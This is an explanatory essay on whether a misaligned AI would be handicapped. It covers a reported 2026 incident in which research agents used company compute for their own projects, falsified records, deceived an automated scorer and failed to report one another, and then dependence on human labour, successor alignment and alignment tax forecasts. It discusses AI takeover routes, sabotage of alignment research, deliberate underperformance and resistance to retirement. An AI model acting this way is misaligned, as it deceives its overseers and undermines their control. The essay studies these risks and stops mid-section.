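The alert that led to the discovery came six days after the attack ended, and more than two months after agents first began leaving messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded in its own report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It acted quickly once it had made the connection. It reported that all work on the research model's family was shut down by 23 July, though it found one more version running on 29 July. It stopped training the model and its derivatives on 25 July.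 METR's investigators could not run the model themselves.

For several days, these agents faced few of the handicaps that a hidden AI is supposed to face. They used OpenAI's computing power to work on their own projects, and they had access to an outside cloud customer's computing environment until 13 July. When staff noticed suspicious activity on 27 June, they linked it to the test and let the test continue, so the agents faced no penalty. A paying customer would probably notice sooner if an agent spent days on something else. But the example suggests that f, the share of activity that an AI can turn to its own purposes, could be far above 2% where nobody is checking the work closely.

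The agents also cooperated easily. More than 50 were using the main message board within a few hours of its creation, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same research model, which OpenAI had trained to collaborate. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether AIs with different goals and developers would find and trust one another as easily.

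The evidence on AI systems watching one another is more troubling. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part because of this. But METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their job, or saw no easy way to do it. Nobody had assigned these agents to monitor the others, and a dedicated monitor might do better. OpenAI's review system, which uses a second model to check risky actions, was not active during the incident, but OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

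The incident doesn't show a treacherous turn. METR attributes the agents' conduct to the test and to a general readiness to help one another, and its report describes no plan to gain lasting power. The agents put considerable effort into deceiving the automated scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contain at least one falsified record, but METR saw only rare and weak signs that they tried to escape human notice. OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. It also found that during one of the research model's training runs, probing beyond the assigned task sometimes earned a reward and became more common. That training could produce this behaviour without any hidden long-term goal.

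METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. As for a wider pattern, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents built by leading AI companies worked against the wishes of the people using them, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

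In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion than the joint report did. She agreed that the agents were not trying hard to be sneaky or to play a long game, but thought they easily could have if they had set out to fool people instead of the scorer. Writing in late August, she expected that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then draw newer and more capable models into it, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as the company handed over more of its work.

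A commenter on Cotra's post preferred a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence its evaluator. If so, the agents' interest in deception might last only as long as the task. In Cotra's scenario it would last much longer, and the company would pay for the computing power throughout.

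## Dependence on human labour, and how long it lasts

The hidden AIs in Cotra's scenario would need people to make their chips, repair the buildings that house them and operate the power stations that supply their electricity. Even if nobody could punish misaligned AIs any more, they would stop running soon after these people stopped working. This dependence is a second temporary handicap, which may outlast the need to hide.

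The aligned side depends on the same workers, so this dependence handicaps a misaligned AI only if people are less willing to work for it. An AI that passes as aligned avoids this handicap because the company that runs it pays the electricians. The handicap begins when people find out what the AI wants and can refuse to work for it. The hidden AI in the earlier example would act openly if its chance of success were above 20%. If most of its workforce would quit once it did, success might be worth only a quarter as much to it, and it would need a chance above 80%.

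### What AIs need to keep running

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes the point at which this dependence ends. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Whether AI meets this definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations but people had still been maintaining them by hand when they died, the AIs might not build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that such a gap between what AI can do and what people have built would last more than a couple of years, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own production.

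AIs would need constant maintenance to keep running, because machines wear out. Robots would have to look after the power supply and data centres, and eventually replace them. At first, the AIs could fit more copies on the same hardware by shrinking themselves or writing more efficient code. Once they could fit no more, they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

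Growing many times larger would be harder still. The AIs would have to find new energy sources and raw materials as the old ones ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require science well beyond today's. She suggests the AIs might eventually run inside microscopic machines that build copies of themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

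The parts of this system are scattered around the world. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) lists some of what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC needs: diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and photolithography machines from a single company in the Netherlands. An AI that controlled every factory in Taiwan would still need all of these and the ships that carry them.

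### Two forecasts

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of her January 2026 post, and more likely than not will within ten. She defended the ten-year forecast in the magazine Asterisk against Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

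Lee's main reason is experience. Six years before the debate he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why. He told a similar story about Waymo, whose driverless cars now work but will take years to replace most taxis.

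Cotra's forecast relies on large gains in general AI intelligence and on companies automating physical work and software at the same time. Lee did not reject the first assumption. As Cotra recalled his view, he wouldn't be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years but lacked the bodies to act. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about robots and factories, on which there is some evidence from late 2026.

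### Hands and repairs

Dancing is easier for robots than picking something up without crushing it. Lee argued that current robot hands fall far short of the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's related worry that robots lack even the sensors needed to produce the right training data. Others reply that robots can use different sensors, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for what cameras miss.

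Cotra thinks intelligence limits robots more than hardware does, and Binder goes further, arguing that hardware is not the bottleneck. Skilled operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Binder argues that factories require dexterity today because people designed them for workers with hands. Lee partly agreed, saying that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs.

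A Chinese car-parts workshop gives some support to both sides. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a dozen or so humanoid robots that load and move parts at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a maker of wheel bearings. At first their hands could not hold the parts steadily. After about 15,000 practice grasps, with adjustments to grip force and software, the success rate on the line rose above 98%. That suggests better control can get more out of the same hands. But the work is simple, and the article's forecast is at least another eight years before robots can weld, paint or fit wiring in car plants. Investors in Chinese robotics have also been shifting money from complete robots to hands and touch sensors, which suggests they see hands as a problem.

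The robots are also slow, taking 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. In a year they processed just over 60,000 parts. If each part took one cycle, a skilled worker could have done the same in about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.

Lee worries even more about durability. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repair after a few days. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour workers around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. At the ZhaoFeng robots' pace, it would take about 15 weeks. In Lee's example, a motor in the elbow wears out after one week and the robot goes back to the factory. By then it would have done about $2,000 worth of work, so the repair would have to cost less than that to be worth doing.

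Training data for robots is also scarce. According to City News Service, a general-purpose robot model usually needs tens of millions of hours of recordings from real machines, and only about 500,000 usable hours exist worldwide. This shortage could end sooner than the others. If their owners shared the recordings, ten thousand robots each working 1,000 hours a year would supply ten million hours in a year.

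### How fast production can grow

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if robots were as good as human bodies and production doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said repairability was much harder to predict. He thought it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable robots.

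Production of the current, less capable robots is growing very fast, though counts differ. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. A Chinese industry body counted more than 40,000 from China alone in the same six months, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Chinese counts for all of 2025 range from 14,400, in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, to about 18,000, in City News Service's article on the car-parts workshop, which also gives a forecast of 62,500 for 2026.

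If production starts at 62,500 in 2026 and doubles every year, the total number built passes 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2039. Both dates fall within the 10 to 20 years that Lee allowed for scaling up. He and Cotra therefore disagree less about how fast production can scale than about whether today's robots are good enough for that period to have started.

Lee said a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and a fivefold rise in a year looks like such a takeoff. But the rise began from a tiny base, and he cared at least as much about cost and repair. Many of the robots go to tourism, research and education rather than industry. Shanghai, which is pushing hard to put robots in factories, aims to have only 8,000 humanoids on production lines by 2028. AgiBot, which says it has built 20,000 robots, told Global Times that building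 a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years are entirely separate challenges.

### Chip factories and unwritten knowledge

Even good robots would need to know what to do. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a certain fault.

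Cotra replied that automating this work would be profitable, so companies would train AI on it before anything went wrong. She added that AI systems might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned the incentive to automate, on which her first reply depends. A chipmaker that replaced its workers would save their wages, but he was not sure that its factories would run any faster. Cotra answered that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so the profit would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that they need expertise that is hard to pass on, and that the routine tasks in existing factories are mostly automated already.

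Chipmakers seem to find automation worth the money. Uko (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*, reports that the three rival memory-chip makers are working on common charging equipment for robots as the industry moves towards unstaffed factories. Manufacturers are adding automation to get more out of their existing factories, which is some evidence against Lee's doubt. Christa (2026), in *Wie Intel seine Chipfabriken auf KI-Agenten vorbereitet*, reports that Intel wants AI agents to prepare decisions, improve production flow and send robots to do jobs. Intel has been automating its chipmaking for decades, but Christa warns that the path to an autonomous factory still has pitfalls.

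The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that two four-legged Spot robots carried out more than 90,000 inspections at the American chipmaker's Singapore site between April and November 2026, completing 99% of their missions. The robots collect data that helps staff predict faults, which falls far short of knowing how to fix them. From early 2027, GlobalFoundries will also be the first chipmaker to test Atlas, a humanoid robot. It and Boston Dynamics, which makes both robots, still have to work out which tasks Atlas could perform.

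Collier raised a further problem, that the incentive to automate may be weaker further up the supply chain. Chips are valuable enough to justify training an AI on one difficult process, but the thousands of ordinary components behind them may not be. Cotra answered that general-purpose robotics could solve this. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training, and she expects physical skills to follow a similar pattern. If she is wrong, companies would have to automate the production of each component separately, and Lee's longer forecast would look more likely.

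### Routes without humanoid robots

Some of this work doesn't need a humanoid robot. The optical modules and memory cards in AI data centres are small and easy to damage, but City News Service reports that an AgiBot robot inserted optical modules accurately to within a millimetre at a Shanghai trade fair. Flexiv's robotic arms already install memory cards in a Shanghai factory. Binder expects machines to stop copying human workstations altogether and to use tools fixed directly to a robotic arm instead of tools shaped for fingers.

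Lee also expects specialised robots to be cheaper, but he draws the opposite conclusion. If a robot fixed to the floor does 95 to 99% of a job, the cheapest option is to hire a person to bring it parts and repair it, and to keep that person while expanding production. He therefore treats humanoids as the warning sign, and would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as evidence that people will remain essential.

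Cotra's alternative to ordinary robots is tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might develop them by directing people and robots in laboratory research. She finds it hard to be confident that this is very unlikely. Lee didn't rule it out, but thought it might take decades. He compared it with flight, where engineers build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways but are nowhere near building something that lands on a branch with a bird's energy efficiency. Robot fingers also don't heal after a cut. The tiny machines are the hardest part of the forecast to test, because humanoid sales and progress in chip factories provide little evidence about them.

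### Thousands of people or tens of millions

AI may be able to manage with far fewer people long before it can do without them entirely. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions. She asked Lee whether a few thousand unskilled people could one day be enough, alongside millions of robots, if they wore cameras and earpieces and the AI told them what to do. Lee thought an AI could run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He thought it would need tens of millions of people, however, not a few thousand.

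His reason is partly geographical. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables, and deal with whatever the machines can't handle at a particular mine in Chile. Even if robots did 99% of each job, the remaining 1% would be spread over so many places that a small group couldn't cover it.

Suppose the supply chain behind AI needs 50 million people today. To produce the same amount, it would need 500,000 people if machines did 99% of the work, and 5,000 if they did 99.99%. Waymo's history suggests how hard that last step might be. Lee said that ten years before the debate, Waymo's software already handled about 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Growth would also raise the number of people needed, since producing twenty times as much at 99% automation would take ten million.

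This complicates Binder's point that a few tasks left to people would not hold back growth for long. The economy could grow very quickly and still need people everywhere, so dependence might last into the period of fast growth, when dependence, like secrecy, would set the misaligned AI back most. If dependence completely stopped a misaligned AI from growing while the aligned side grew at 3% a year, ten years of it would multiply the aligned side's odds by about 1.35, and 50 years by about 4.5. At the growth rate of 0.8 a year that an automated economy might reach, two years would multiply them by about five.

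An AI that needs fewer people could also find them more easily. Cotra argued that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI, find out how many people it really needs, and track how that number changes.

### When people become a burden

In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra described the change by considering what would happen to an industry's output if all its people stopped working. At present, output in every major sector would fall to zero. Tractors greatly increase harvests, for example, but they need farmers to run them. Adequacy is her term for the first point at which machines could keep a sector going, however badly. At parity, removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing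 the people would increase output. Chess has reached this stage, since a human partner now only hinders a strong computer.

Cotra applies these terms to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything from chips and factory equipment to power stations. She thinks AI research is close to adequacy and might even have passed it, since nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely do it. She expects parity in research roughly two years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn physical skills from far less data, and production would then mostly depend on building enough machines for them to control.

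Bare self-sufficiency corresponds roughly to adequacy in production. An AI that wiped out humanity at that point would survive, but its output would collapse, so the handicap would shrink gradually from then on. At production supremacy the handicap would be gone. Feeding and managing people would then take more resources than they contributed, and only the aligned side would have to support them. Cotra thinks that by then every country would rely entirely on automated armed forces, so AI systems could take over the world easily if they wanted to.

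### Getting human help before then

A misaligned AI doesn't have to wait for robots if it can get people to work for it. The simplest way is to pay them. Workers may never learn who is really employing them, and some will take the money even if they do. If wages make up half of the AI's costs and it has to pay double the usual wage, it gets two thirds as much for each dollar. That is a serious handicap, but a much smaller one than having no workers. The AI could also persuade people that its cause is good, or gain control of a government or company that already commands a large workforce.

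Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place. An AI would have to be self-sufficient to kill everyone and survive, but to take over it would need only enough obedient workers. It might recruit thousands of them quietly, but if it needed tens of millions, as Lee thinks, it would probably need something closer to a state.

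An AI would need this help for a limited time. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AIs better than any human expert at computer-based work would probably arrive in the early 2030s. They could then use human labour to build robots, and might be able to do all the work of making more AIs within a year or two. She expected this whether people were still in control or the AIs had already taken over.

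Binder's model suggests that the change to an automated economy might take longer on a large scale. Even if AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived today, total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take about four years. He thinks factories might need more human workers during the boom. If an AI stopped cooperating with people at the start of this period, they would have a reason to withhold their labour when it needed that labour most.

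## Misaligned AI's difficulty in aligning its own successors

Even a misaligned AI with enough robots or willing workers would fall behind other AI systems if people kept developing better models, unless it built a more capable system or turned itself into one. The new system might not share the original's goals. In *Successor alignment*, the online forum contributors elifland and niplav use the term "successor alignment problem" for the task of building more capable AIs that are aligned to their maker.

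The argument that this problem would hold a misaligned AI back has four steps:

1. To gain influence over the long run, the AI has to become more capable or build something that is.
2. Nobody, including the AI, knows how to make sure that a more capable system has the goals its maker wants.
3. A more capable system with different goals would compete with its maker for resources, and would probably win.
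4. An AI that understood all this would put off improving itself until it could align the result.

*If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online essay, makes roughly this argument and concludes that a misaligned AI could not rapidly improve itself. It allows one exception, a misaligned AI that can solve alignment. Most of the disagreement is about how likely that exception is.

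### Salib's argument

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib starts from the usual reasons to fear advanced AI: an AI can be very capable whatever its goals are, most goals give it a reason to protect itself and gather resources, and alignment is hard. The first two are true whoever builds the AI. In his example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger one to collect steel, and the steel AI starts taking apart the computers the first one runs on.

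Alignment might still be easier for an AI than for people, because it could copy its own goals. Its objective function, the formula that scores its behaviour during training, is code that it could reuse to train a successor. But if the formula rewards an AI only for paperclips it makes itself, the successor has a reason to displace its maker. The maker could avoid this by giving both systems a shared score, but this helps only if the maker cares about that score.

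Salib thinks a successor might not care at all about the first AI's goal. Training can produce an AI that pursues something that merely accompanied high scores, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment, an AI learned to open locked chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. An AI trained to make paperclips might similarly come to value bending metal. If its successor found casting faster, the successor might come to value casting, which would be worthless to the first AI.

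To pass on the goal it actually has, an AI would need to find that goal among its billions of parameters. People don't know how to do this either, so Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people.

### The order in which three abilities arise

In Salib's account, whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on whether it can improve itself, see the risk of doing so, and align the result. These three abilities can arise in six orders. He rates the danger of each order, then asks how dangerous the world would be if that order were the likely one.

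| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align the result | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves itself without pausing | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low | Low |
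| Align, see risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib expects AI to gain easier abilities before harder ones, so he expects it to recognize the risk of self-improvement first, then learn to improve itself, and learn to align the result last. To recognize the risk, an AI only has to understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. Deliberate self-improvement also takes expertise in machine learning. Aligned AIs are rare among capable ones, so a search for one would probably turn up many unaligned AIs first. Human experience fits this ranking, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

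He also argues that if he is wrong about the order, the reason would usually be good news. Alignment could come before self-improvement only if it were easier, and since people can already improve AI, they would then probably solve alignment soon. Alignment could come before an AI saw the risk only if it happened without anyone trying. That would be bad if AIs automatically adopted the goals of whatever built them, but Salib finds it hard to think of a mechanism for this. It would be good if all capable minds arrived at the same moral principles and those matched human values.

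He predicts that AI progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs have any influence over it. People would then have a fair chance of solving alignment before superhuman AI exists. They could waste that chance by building superhuman AI themselves, or by running millions of copies of a human-level AI that together performed as well as a superhuman system.

The plateau Salib predicts would come only if AIs with goals of their own were doing AI research and could refuse or sabotage it. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, observe that models increasingly help to build their own successors by generating training data, evaluating saved versions and steering training runs. A model that does this because people asked it to may never consider whether its successor will share its goals. Salib leaves such tools out of his argument, though he regards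 them as a serious danger.

Ranking the abilities by difficulty also doesn't establish how far apart in time an AI would gain them. Salib's expected order holds whether an AI learns to align its successors a month or 30 years after learning to build them.

### Upgrades and copies

Many improvements carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. It could run on faster chips, add memory, use better search tools, or train narrow systems for particular jobs. People use calculators and take medication to help them concentrate, and few worry that this will change what they care about. An AI could also make one small change at a time, test itself after each, and keep backups. The safe changes might make it better at judging the riskier ones.

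Salib accepts that better hardware is a low-risk route but considers it limited. The AI might have to build a chip factory, which would give people a chance to notice. He also thinks running much faster could change how an AI behaves, as it probably would for a human mind.

Backups also have a weakness, because an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore its old version. The AI could leave the old version in charge while it tested the new one, but the old version would then be as vulnerable to a treacherous turn as people are.

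Gradual change might make it easier for a misaligned AI to pass on its goals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, described an argument he had heard elsewhere that a mind that changes continuously can check at each step whether it still has the same goals. This may be why it seems easier to trust a smarter version of oneself than a new machine. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that developers usually train a larger network from scratch, although they might be able to widen or deepen an existing one. The argument may therefore not apply to the usual way of making AI more capable.

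An AI could also copy itself instead of building a new system. Salib worries that copies can be rivals. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that it bends itself, each copy will aim to maximise its own metal-bending instead of the original's. He expects such goals to be common because training has to reward an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere in the world. An AI could limit the danger by deleting each copy once its task was finished and not letting copies make copies.

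Experiments by Hao and Ho suggest that models can learn to treat copies as themselves. They trained versions of five models with public parameters on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, which contained no preferences or goals. Before this training, the models judged an identical copy to be themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. Versions trained to identify with their parameters, objective or preferences did so in 70 to 83% of answers, while versions trained to identify with a single running process never did.

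Hao and Ho then proposed shutting the model down and giving its work to the identical copy. Versions that identified with their objective approved in 95% of answers, while those that identified with a running process approved in 11%. Whether copies are rivals may therefore depend on details of training that developers rarely specify. The models had no tools and were answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, so the results are weak evidence about what an AI would do with real copies.

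Copying matters for the growth model because an AI that owns machines could grow by running more copies of itself, without building a successor. Others would still pull ahead as they developed better models.

### Whether a misaligned AI's goals are easier to pass on

In AI 2027, a misaligned system called Agent-4 builds Agent-5 and aligns it to itself, apparently at the first attempt. Filan asked Lifland why this should be easy for Agent-4 if alignment is so hard for people. Lifland was most confident that the difference was effort. He guessed that Agent-4 would put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers had, after adjusting for quality. He therefore expects the exception to the argument, a misaligned AI that can solve alignment. He still expects the work to slow Agent-4 down, because it deliberately delays its research on new capabilities to gain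 time for alignment.

He also suggested that the AI might only need to repeat something that has already happened. Training has produced at least one system with Agent-4's goals, so training a similar network in a similar way might well produce them again. People, by contrast, are trying to produce an outcome they have never seen. If training tends to push AIs towards wanting power for its own sake, a successor might acquire that goal whatever Agent-4 did.

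Filan objected that an AI wants power for itself, so an Agent-5 with the same goal would want to take power from Agent-4. In the scenario, Agent-4 is unsure what all its goals are, and it gives Agent-5 the goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 then doesn't have to write its goals down if Agent-5 serves it reliably, but getting a more capable system to serve someone reliably is most of the alignment problem.

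There is little evidence so far about how well an AI's goals survive changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes 54 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts, the written instructions that guide their behaviour. Some values stayed very stable, and three appeared in all the models, but Gemini kept changing its persona. Only the prompts changed, not the underlying networks, so the results don't show whether goals would survive training a new network.

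Hao and Ho tested whether models would choose to pass themselves on. They told each model that it had built a more capable successor and would soon be retired. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, make it obey the model, or make it obey the human operator. The original models chose the operator 96% of the time. Versions trained to identify with their model family, objective or preferences chose continuation 43 to 48% of the time. The scenario guaranteed that any choice would work, so the results show some willingness to pass on goals but don't test the ability to do it.

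### Building a successor without solving the problem

Some AIs may not care whether their successors share their goals. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful misaligned AIs, and 99 of them hold back from building successors. The remaining one builds a successor without worrying about its goals. If that AI and its successors keep doubling their resources while the others' resources stay constant, they hold more than the other 99 combined after seven doublings. Competition would then favour AIs that don't care about passing on their goals. AIs that serve people couldn't safely copy this strategy, because each new generation would have to preserve human values.

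Even an AI that does care might take the risk if it had rivals. Salib hopes that AIs could avoid an arms race more easily than countries can. They might let one another inspect their code, exact copies could predict each other's behavior, and there would be only a few of them at first. He also suggests they might sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs, to stop people from building something stronger. But he grants that people could keep producing capable AIs until there were too many to coordinate.

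Human progress in AI also makes waiting less attractive. The prospect of replacement can push a hidden AI into acting early or into building a successor too soon. Suppose a successor would be worth 100 to the AI if it shared the AI's goals and nothing if it didn't. If staying as it is were worth 50, the AI would need a better than even chance of getting a successor that shared its goals. If its developer were about to retire it, staying might be worth only 2, and a 3% chance would be enough. A misaligned AI inside a company that releases new models every few months may therefore gamble on a successor that it can't reliably align.

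A misaligned AI could also try to delay its replacement. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen expects that Agent-4 might be reluctant to create Agent-5 without strong guarantees, and might underperform on purpose. Lifland thinks an AI that can't align the next generation has perhaps the strongest case for escaping from its company. He doesn't expect escape to work well, because the leading companies control most of the chips and their AIs would outpace the one that left.

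A third possibility is that the AI bargains with people. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses offers that developers could make to misaligned AIs in return for cooperation. Suitable AIs would have goals that people can satisfy with fairly few resources, and little chance of taking over or of building a successor that shares their goals and could take over. An AI that knew how to align its successor would have less reason to accept a deal.

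### How long the handicap lasts

If a misaligned AI has to solve successor alignment only once, the handicap is temporary. For example, if waiting for a solution lowers its growth rate by 0.3 for two years and the alignment tax is a constant 0.05, the wait delays parity by 12 years. Once it has a solution, the AI can build successors without further delay, while the alignment tax continues to slow people's growth.

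If the misaligned AI has to solve the alignment problem again for each generation of successors, its growth is also slowed permanently. Suppose the aligned side loses five percentage points of growth a year to the alignment tax, and the misaligned AI loses three to aligning its successors. The misaligned AI then grows only two points a year faster and reaches parity after about 230 years instead of 92. If both sides lost the same amount of growth, it would never catch up.

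Whether a misaligned AI could solve alignment once or would have to solve it again for each successor depends on what a solution looks like. If the AI learned to read and set the goals of any network, it could probably use the same method every time. If it relied on testing each successor, it would need new tests as successors became better at passing the old ones. The same distinction applies to the alignment tax. Even a recurring problem would end when no better AI was left to build. Lifland expects intelligence to have limits, while Filan thought it might take ages to reach them.

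Failing to align a new system has different consequences for the two sides. When people fail, the new system may take resources from the aligned side. Suppose 1% of the aligned side's resources pass to misaligned AIs this way in each generation, and the two sides otherwise grow equally fast. The aligned side's share of total resources then falls from 99% to about 60% after 50 generations, and to half after about 68.

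A misaligned AI that fails to align its successor may lose everything it cares about, but the resources go to another misaligned AI. People gain nothing unless the two fight or waste resources in the handover. The successor problem therefore helps the aligned side mainly by making misaligned AIs wait or spend effort on safety. A misaligned AI that ignores the problem avoids most of that delay and effort.

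### Whether one side's solution helps the other

Salib describes a race to solve alignment. If people win it, they can align existing AIs, which would then build only aligned successors. If misaligned AIs win, they can improve themselves without fear.

But a solution might not stay with whoever found it. Suppose human researchers published a reliable way to read the goals inside a network. A hidden misaligned AI could use it to find its own goals and pass them on to its successor, which would end its handicap. Its developer could use the same method to discover that it was misaligned and shut it down. Because developers control the networks, they would probably get to use the method first, except on AIs that had already escaped. They would lose this advantage if they let the AI carry out the inspection.

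A misaligned AI might find a way to align its successors that is no use to people. If it repeated its own training and got the same goals again, people would learn only how to make more AIs like it. If it instead found a way to give a network any goal its maker chose, people could use that method for human goals. Only the second kind of solution would support Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, because the aligned side could copy it.

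The AI would have strong reasons to keep such a method secret. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does its company's alignment research and sabotages it so that the next generation serves Agent-4. A company in that position would have to notice that its best researcher was holding back on a problem nobody else there could solve.

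## How the alignment tax changes as AI becomes more capable

In the growth model, the alignment tax either stayed constant or shrank from the start. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) instead expects the tax to start low, peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent (somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning), and then settle at a small long-run level. People would then have one hard period to get through.

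### Safety tax functions

Cotton-Barratt, who writes for Forethought, measures the tax as total spending on safety divided by total spending on making the technology more capable. Both totals include research and the cost of applying it. With a fixed budget, a 10% tax leaves a developer about 91% for capabilities, and a 100% tax leaves half. A safety tax function gives the tax required at each level of a dangerous technology's capability.

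Some safety problems are "once-and-done". For example, error-correcting codes add spare digits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Once engineers had developed these codes, they could use them on any noisy line for a trivial share of the total cost. When safety problems are of this kind, total safety spending levels off, and the tax falls as capability spending grows. In contrast, computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in software gives attackers new ways in and defenders have to keep spending.

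Most real problems need both one-time work and ongoing overhead. Error-correcting codes permanently use a little of every communication line's capacity, while security engineers can often fix a particular flaw for good. Aligning AI might similarly take a large burst of research followed by a small permanent overhead.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the tax's peak matters most. Developers could fairly easily sustain a tax that never rose above 0.1%, but spending a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination. A sudden peak is also hard to manage, because after a large jump in capability almost all new work may have to go into safety for a while. People may tolerate a short peak more readily than a long one. The long-run tax matters because competitors eventually have time to exploit anyone who bears it.

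Suppose that in the growth model the tax lowers the aligned side's growth rate by 0.02 for five years, by 0.4 for the next five, and by 0.001 after that. Over the first ten years, this reduces the logarithm of the odds by 2.1. With the same starting odds and five-year handicap as before, people would still be ahead by about 54 to 1 after ten years, and the long-run tax would take about 4,000 more years to bring the two sides to parity. If the peak tax were twice as high, the odds after ten years would be about 7 to 1.

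Cotton-Barratt expects the alignment tax to peak because a powerless technology needs little safety work and a mature one has no safety research left to do. In between, developers pay for research and safeguards at the same time. He allows that the tax could peak several times, or never rise above its long-run level if developers finish the safety research early. The tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so keeping the risk below 1% might require a far higher tax than keeping it below 10%.

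### Why the peak might come in the middle

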